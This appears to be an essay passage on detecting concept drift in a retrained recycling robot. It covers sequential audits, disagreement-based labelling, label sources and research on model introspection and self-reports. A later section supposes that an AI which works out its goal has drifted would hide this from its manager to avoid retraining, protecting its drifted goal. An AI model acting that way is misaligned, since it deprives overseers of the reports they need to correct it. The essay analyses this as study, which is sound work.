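Testing by betting limits the chance of a false alarm over an indefinite period, which DDM's thresholds don't. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) builds on this method. The plant can treat its assays as bets by an imaginary gambler, who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that at most 2% of kept items are not aluminium. She multiplies her money by 5 when an assay finds another metal and by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.918, when it finds aluminium. If the true rate is 2%, her average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so she has no advantage. Ville's inequality then implies that her chance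 of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The plant can therefore check her total after every assay and raise the alarm at £20. If she starts when the alloy arrives, she passes £20 at the 21st item.

But if she had started 300 assays earlier, she would have less than a millionth of a pound left by then. The plant has to restart the bet from time to time, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To control this, Balachandran (2026) gives each successive audit a smaller share of a fixed error budget in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. If the k-th audit's share is proportional to 1/k², the total stays within the budget over any number of audits.

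### Old test items and fresh ones

The plant could avoid most of the cost by assaying a set of items once and running them past the robot after every retraining. A set of 100 cans and 100 lacquered lids would quickly show whether a new version had begun to keep the lids or had stopped recognising a familiar kind of can. But a set that the plant collected before the first delivery of the new alloy would contain none of it, so the robot's score would stay the same while the bin filled up with the alloy.

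A fixed set also becomes less informative with use. Engineers who keep choosing whichever version scores best on it will eventually favour versions that suit those particular items. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a case in which preventing this takes about 67,000 examples for 32 rounds of changes, with developers able to respond to every result.

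Fresh samples can include new kinds of item, but a small sample often misses rare ones. If 1% of kept items are of a new kind, 60 random draws have only about a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 draws. Even a sample that includes a new item may not set off the alarm. If none of the new items are aluminium, the error rate rises from 2% to about 3%, and the chance of four or more errors in 60 assays is only 11%.

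The plant can improve these odds by assaying a few items from each new supplier. If all of a supplier's containers are alloy, one assay will reveal it. Balachandran's method can similarly be used to audit known groups separately, such as languages or types of document, but it offers no guarantee for groups that nobody has identified.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses some labels where errors seem likely and the rest to explore elsewhere. It also tracks the average of the few largest errors, because averaging over all items would dilute a local change. If one of a robot's 60 decisions is completely wrong and the rest are correct, its average error is 0.017, but the average of its three largest errors is 0.33.

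### Labelling where two versions disagree

To find out whether retraining has made the robot worse, the engineers can run a stored old version alongside the new one and assay only the items on which the two disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the new version keeps everything the old one kept, plus 20 steel lids and ten aluminium cans with a matt black coating. Assaying these 30 items shows that the new version makes 20 new errors and corrects ten old ones, so it makes ten more errors overall. The other 970 items can't affect this difference, because the versions are either both right or both wrong about each of them. This method is much more efficient than choosing items at random, since 30 random draws would include, on average, only about one of the disputed items.

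Balachandran develops this idea into a procedure called DISCERN. If the versions disagree on a share ρ of inputs, their error rates can't differ by more than ρ. Here ρ is 3%, so a plant that would tolerate a rise of 5 percentage points needs no assays. If the tolerated rise is smaller than ρ, DISCERN samples the disagreements until the evidence is strong enough. In tests with harmless updates and a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of audits needed no labels. When the versions disagreed too often for that, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled every input until it had enough evidence. These tests covered only classification tasks, and the language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

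The guarantee holds only if engineers choose items using no information about their true labels beyond what was available beforehand. A plant that assayed only the disputed items that customers had complained about would find mostly errors, even if the new version was better overall.

Zhou and colleagues use an AI judge to help choose which disagreements people should label. The usual approach concentrates on cases where the judge is uncertain, but in their simulations it needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Suppose the judge is 99% confident that only the new version is right. The usual approach rarely samples such cases, so it has to give a large weight to each one it does sample. If the old version turns out to be right instead, the judge's large error gets that large weight too. The approach must bet cautiously to allow for this, even if it never happens.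 Zhou and colleagues instead sample each case at least in proportion to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, and their method needed fewer labels than the others they tested.

All these savings come from ignoring items on which the versions agree. In Balachandran's words, an agreed item contributes zero to the difference "no matter what the true label is". Suppose the alloy arrives in the same week as the retraining, replacing 32 pieces of aluminium. Both versions keep it, so the assays of disputed items still correctly show that the new version makes ten more errors than the old one, but they don't show that both versions now make another 32 errors.

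If only the world has changed, the stored and current versions are identical and never disagree. DISCERN would then correctly certify, without any labels, that the current version is no worse than the stored one, but this would not show whether either version still collected only aluminium. The plant therefore also needs to assay some items on which the versions agree. Thirty random assays of items that both versions keep would include at least one piece of the alloy about 92% of the time.

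### Methods that need few labels

Other methods use fewer labels by requesting them only when another signal suggests a change. Yu and colleagues first test for changes in the inputs or in the classifier's uncertainty, which requires no labels. Only if that test finds a possible change do they label recent items and run a second test to confirm it. On one artificial dataset, their best method used 29% of the labels and scored 0.92 for detection, compared with 0.79 for DDM with all the labels. But on a dataset in which the correct labels changed while the distribution of inputs stayed the same, their methods requested no labels and detected nothing, while DDM scored 0.94. A two-stage method of this kind would never send the plant's alloy to the laboratory.

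CDSeer, which Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed partly at the telecommunications company Ericsson, requests labels regularly whatever the inputs look like. It works as follows:

1. Group the latest inputs, typically 1,000 of them, into clusters of similar items.
2. Have an expert label one item from each cluster.
3. Spread those labels to similar items and use them to train an "inspector" model.
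4. Raise an alarm if the inspector and the deployed model begin to disagree more often.

CDSeer needed labels for only 0.6% to 0.8% of the data. On three datasets whose inputs did not drift, it detected 80% to 100% of the changes, but 29% to 52% of its alarms were false.

The alloy would still be difficult for CDSeer. In one of those datasets, a change reversed the correct label of every input, so almost any labelled item could reveal it. At the plant, only about 8% of the items with an aluminium-type scan are now alloy, and they all fall in the same cluster as the aluminium. If the expert labels one item from that cluster, it will be aluminium about 92% of the time, and CDSeer will then give the alloy the same label. Pham and colleagues even let experts swap a chosen item for an easier one to label from the same cluster, assuming the two are interchangeable.

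Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a few true labels with many labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = M + (T − S),

where M is the error rate on the unlabelled items according to the other model. T and S are the error rates on the labelled items according to the true labels and the other model respectively. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for one that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

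Suppose the plant used a second network that recognised steel lids but couldn't tell the alloy from aluminium. M and S would both be about 2%, and T, from the assays, would be about 10%. The estimate would be 2% + (10% − 2%) = 10%, which is correct. But the 8 percentage points added to M would come entirely from the assays, so the second network wouldn't help the plant find the alloy sooner.

True labels can also arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its true label a "blind period". It may last days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report the charges, and years for insurance claims. If the plant's laboratory takes two weeks, the robot will collect 448 pieces of alloy before the first result arrives. A less accurate test with same-day results might therefore be more useful.

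### Where the labels come from

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests generating substitute labels from rules of thumb, knowledge bases or other models when true labels are slow or expensive to obtain. Such labels can be useful even if they contain mistakes, but the greater danger is that they contain the same mistakes as the system under test.

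Two technicians could label the kept items instead of the laboratory. One mislabels 3% of them at random. When the alloy arrives, the share she labels "not aluminium" rises from about 5% to about 12%, so a plant that knew her usual rate could notice the change. The other never mislabels a can or a lid, but he identifies metals by their appearance and takes the alloy for aluminium, so his figure stays at 2%. He would have seemed the better labeller in any test before the first delivery. Hiring a second person with the same habit wouldn't help, because the two would agree that every piece of alloy was aluminium.

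People can also take their labels from the system. New staff may learn what aluminium looks like from the robot's own bin, or see its decision before labelling and simply confirm it. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that an AI judge can overstate the benefit of an update if the judge shares the biases of the signal that developers used to create the update.

The table shows how much this dependence can weaken the 60-item audit after the alloy arrives, if the labels contain no other mistakes.

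| Source of the labels | Share labelled "not aluminium" | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10% | 86% |
| Technician who recognises half the alloy | 6% | 49% |
| Laboratory for 30% of items, robot's decision for the rest | 3% | 11% |
| Technician who recognises none of the alloy | 2% | 3% |

In the last row, the alarm is no more likely than it was before the alloy arrived.

Labellers can also change what they mean by a word. The plant might test for this by occasionally mixing old reference cases in with the new items. If staff reject a can that they used to call aluminium, their standard has become narrower. But if they have started to call the alloy "aluminium" too, they will still label every old aluminium can correctly. To detect a wider standard, the reference cases must include items that staff should reject, such as magnesium and zinc parts, though they can only include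 look-alikes that somebody has thought of.

Even a laboratory's verdict can change when the metal has not. Suppose buyers raise the minimum aluminium content from 90% to 95%. A can with 93% would have passed last year and would fail now, so an audit might report a change although neither the robot nor the deliveries had changed. The plant can guard against this by storing each item's measured composition as well as its label, so that engineers could apply either standard to both years.

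### What a failed audit means

Suppose an audit of 60 kept items finds one steel lid and five pieces of the alloy. The engineers know that the robot's choices depart from the laboratory's standard more often than before. They can run the stored network on the same scans to see whether retraining caused this. If the stored network also keeps the alloy, retraining didn't cause the robot to keep those five pieces.

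The assays don't settle whether the five pieces are errors or belong to a new referent, because theories of reference give different answers. "Aluminium or the alloy" may also be a better category for the plant's purposes, just as a self-adjusting cancer detector might arrive at a better medical category than its doctors had. Buyers could investigate that by melting the two metals together and testing the result. This would give evidence about whether the category was useful, but not about what the robot's concept referred to.

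If the manager wants only aluminium, she should stop the robot from keeping the alloy, whether or not its concept has drifted. Because the two metals give identical scans, retraining the robot on the laboratory's labels won't be enough, and she will also have to give it the density readings.

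## Whether a system can report the change and would want to correct it

The manager can give the robot density readings only after someone discovers that it is collecting the alloy. Audits could reveal this, but it would be easier if the robot told her. Suppose a language model controls the robot, so that she can question it. It could report that its activations had changed, that its behaviour had changed, or that its concept of aluminium now referred to something else. Researchers have tested reports of the first two kinds, with mixed results.

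### Reports of changed activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. The results first appeared with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). To get a vector for the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for similar requests about other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

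A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and gave a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

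These models had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. The robot would also have had no hint, because nobody at the plant could warn it that its concept was about to drift.

A hundred trials without a false alarm are also compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose 1% of retrainings cause a change of the kind Lindsey injected, and the robot reports 20% of such changes. Only about 6% of its reports would be correct if the false-alarm rate were 3%, compared with about 67% if it were 0.1%. At either rate, if the robot reported nothing, the chance that a change had occurred would fall only from 1% to about 0.8%.

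Models also seem better at noticing an injection than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. One, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, injections also led it to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported an injected thought more often.

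Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models that detect concepts injected into their activations may detect only that something is unusual. They used prompts to tell each model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Two models that had detected real injections often reported an injection here too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt and an injection, neither could reliably tell the two apart.

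However, the ability to detect injections may depend on a specific mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced this ability in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to many different injections and suppress later features that favour answering "no". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Before its later training, the model claimed to detect injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Retraining a robot could therefore change both the concept and the robot's ability to report the change.

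Other tests have found that models have little or no ability to report interventions. In Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of the eight open models tested could tell real interventions from sham ones better than chance, although their activations contained the necessary information. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed words in 19 models' answers while the models were writing them. Every model assigned lower probability to the text that followed, but almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned a problem attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo or a joke. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained to report internal signals can score well even when their reports don't depend on those signals, and that interventions during training improve the reports.

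Even perfect anomaly detection by models would be of limited use against referent drift. When the alloy arrives, the activations are the same as for aluminium, so there is no anomaly to detect. After retraining, the new activations are normal for the new network.

### Reports of changed behaviour

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models can describe habits they acquired in training, even though no training example described those habits. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three experiments on open models. In one, they trained a model to choose risky gambles over safe ones and then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. With a small change to a single layer, all of that model's answers described the trained habit correctly. So did 85% of answers from a model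 trained to write insecure code, and 56% and 66% of answers from models trained to trick people into saying a particular word.

Adding a single vector to the activations produced almost the same self-descriptions. The vector may make the model favour risk and also output the word "risk" when asked, without the model observing its own choices. Vectors from the gambling and coding experiments rarely worked when swapped, with only 10% to 22% of answers describing the habit in question.

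A model's description of itself can also improve faster than its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models more harmful in general, and then on correct answers. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, with observed harmfulness based on the worst of ten answers to each question.

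| Training so far | Observed harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times. But corrective training reduced them by 77%, while observed harmfulness fell by only 39%. An engineer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair worked much better than it did.

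Some harmful models don't report a change when they have to choose between two descriptions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six versions of one model on different kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Three versions almost always chose a description of a misaligned system as the better match for themselves. The other three always chose the description of an aligned system, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of questions.

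*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of each situation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The models seemed to know how AI assistants usually behave but not how their own behaviour differed from that.

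Training models to predict their own behaviour can help them report changes in it. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that trained models adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, though, training a model on records of its behaviour also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. A robot that retrained every month might likewise accurately report how it behaved the previous month rather than how it behaves now.

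### Reports of a changed referent

The researchers could check all these reports because Lindsey knew which vector he had injected, and Betley and colleagues knew which habits they had trained. To check a report that "aluminium" had changed its referent, someone would have to know the history of the metal on the belt and which parts of that history determine what "aluminium" refers to. A researcher could not create such a change just by injecting a vector for "refers to the alloy", because reference depends partly on things outside the network.

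Suppose two plants have identical robots, with the same weights and activations. One plant's robot has received only aluminium, while the other's has received only the alloy for years. A robot's report depends only on its internal state, so both robots give the same report. If externalism is right and their concepts now refer to different metals, the same report about which metal that is can't be true of both. Even perfect access to its own internal state wouldn't let a robot correct the report, because, whatever theory of reference is right, that state doesn't record which plant the robot is in.

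A system can learn a lot from its own weights when the fault is in the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters found damage in a copy of itself by comparing the largest weight in each of many matrices with the typical one. It then limited every weight that was more than 15 times the median. Inspecting the weights would not reveal a change in which metal is on the belt, because the direction for aluminium looks equally normal whichever metal is there.

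### Working out the change from evidence

A robot with sensors, records and the ability to experiment could reason as a chemist would. This seems to be the best reply to the argument from the two plants, because these robots would no longer have the same evidence. Suppose the robot has a density sensor and a crate of items that engineers labelled "aluminium" before the new deliveries. It could proceed as follows:

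1. It finds that items with the same scan have one of two densities.
2. It checks the delivery records and finds that the lighter items all come from the new supplier.
3. It measures the items in the crate and finds none of the lighter kind.
4. It infers that its concept now applies to a metal that was absent when the engineers taught it the concept.

The robot could make this valuable discovery without special access to its own network. Like an audit, the discovery would not settle whether the alloy is an error or part of a new referent, so the robot is no worse off than the engineers on that question.

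The robot may be no better placed than an outside observer to notice the change. When Blandfort and Pawar gave records of a model's behaviour to the model itself and to a separate model, the separate model made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. The robot's main advantage is that it handles every item and can easily squeeze or weigh a doubtful one.

The manager would also have to choose her words carefully. If the robot's concept has come to refer to either metal, and the robot uses that concept to interpret the word "aluminium", the robot can truthfully answer yes when she asks whether it collects only aluminium. She would learn more by asking whether anything in the bin differs in density from the items in the crate. The density figures let them discuss the old metal without relying on the disputed concept.

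### Which goal the robot would protect

Being able to investigate doesn't give the robot a reason to investigate, or to act on what it finds. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argues that a system with a goal will usually try to keep it, because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. He imagines a system that loves books and foresees that an arsonist could make it enjoy burning them. Its future self would destroy the books it now values, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

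The argument does not depend on where the present goal came from. Suppose the robot scores one point for each item of its target metal and loses one for any other item it keeps. A day's deliveries contain 360 pieces of aluminium and 32 of the alloy, and the density sensor would let it reject the alloy if it restored its old concept. Leaving out the lids, its scores are as follows:

| Goal used to judge | Keep both metals | Keep only aluminium |
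|---|---|---|
| Original goal: aluminium | 328 | 360 |
| Drifted goal: either metal | 392 | 360 |

Before the drift, the robot would gain 32 points a day by preventing it, but afterwards it would lose 32 points a day by restoring the old concept. If it could also foresee that the manager would retrain it once she learned about the alloy, it would have a reason not to tell her. A system capable enough to work out the change might therefore be less willing to report it.

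Omohundro's argument suggests that agents will protect their goals from changes they can foresee. This protection fails against silent drift because the agent doesn't notice it, and the agent then protects the new goal in the same way. If the referent changes gradually, the agent may protect each stage in turn, even though its original goal would have led it to resist the whole process.

If collecting the alloy is only an error, the robot has a good reason to correct it. Its goal still concerns aluminium, and learning to reject the alloy would raise its score from 328 to 360. If the robot stops collecting the alloy after learning about the two densities, without new instructions, that suggests it was pursuing aluminium all along, much as Putnam's Englishman would have accepted a chemist's correction about water. But a robot might also reject the alloy because its programmers added a rule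 about density.

The argument also assumes an agent that can predict the effects of changes to itself and choose between them. The robot in the original example only decides which items to pick up, so it would neither resist a repair nor ask for one. Vaugrante and colleagues give limited evidence about more capable systems. Their models' average score for harmful preferences in hypothetical situations rose from zero to 0.92 after training on wrong trivia answers, then fell to 0.09 after training on correct ones. The models' stated preferences changed with each round, but the questions did not cover whether they wanted their earlier preferences back, and the models had no way to refuse the second round.

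In a small-scale parallel, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer, and the model later described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it described the word as intentional. A system that consults its altered internal states may therefore endorse the results of the alteration.

### Deferring to the designers

Bostrom notes that an agent may also have preferences about what its goals should be. Designers could use this by giving the robot the goal of collecting whatever they meant by "aluminium". The robot's concept of aluminium would then be its best estimate of what they meant, and the robot could improve its score by correcting that estimate.

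Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the designers meant to include the alloy. If it keeps all 32 pieces, its expected gain is 32 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6.4 points. If it asks first and keeps them only if the answer is yes, its expected gain is 32 × 0.6 = 19.2 points. Asking adds 12.8 points a day, so the robot has a reason to report the alloy and accept the manager's answer. But if it were certain that the designers meant to include the alloy, asking would add nothing. A robot whose goal is to defer to people therefore has a reason to ask only while it has doubts.

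The robot must also interpret the words "designers" and "meant" using learned concepts, which can drift too. Suppose it learned to identify designers from messages sent by the plant's engineers, all of whom used administrator accounts. Years later, the supplier's technicians also have such accounts. If the concept has come to refer to anyone with an administrator account, the robot will defer to these technicians, whose company sold the plant the alloy. Similarly, the robot might learn what people mean from the items they approve. Its concept of what people mean could then come to refer to whatever they approve, and staff who can't see the difference between the metals approve both.

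Adding another clause, such as "whoever the designers meant by 'designers'", doesn't solve this, because the robot has to interpret that clause too. Deference can still help if it relies on concepts that are more stable or easier to check than "aluminium". For example, the plant can verify who someone is with a signed list, and correct a mistake about the list without analysing any metal. This helps less if one round of retraining can change all the concepts together.

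Designers must also decide which point in time the standard refers to. If the goal is what staff mean by "aluminium" now, the robot will follow them if they begin to use the word for the alloy, and it could raise its score by encouraging that change. If the goal is what the designers meant when they wrote it, later changes in usage don't matter, but the robot has to rely on old records and people's memories. Those records may not contain an answer if the designers never considered a look-alike alloy.

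A physical standard avoids some of these difficulties. The plant could define the target as the same metal as the items in the crate, but the robot also has to interpret "same metal". If it has learned to judge sameness by comparing scans, it will decide that the alloy matches.
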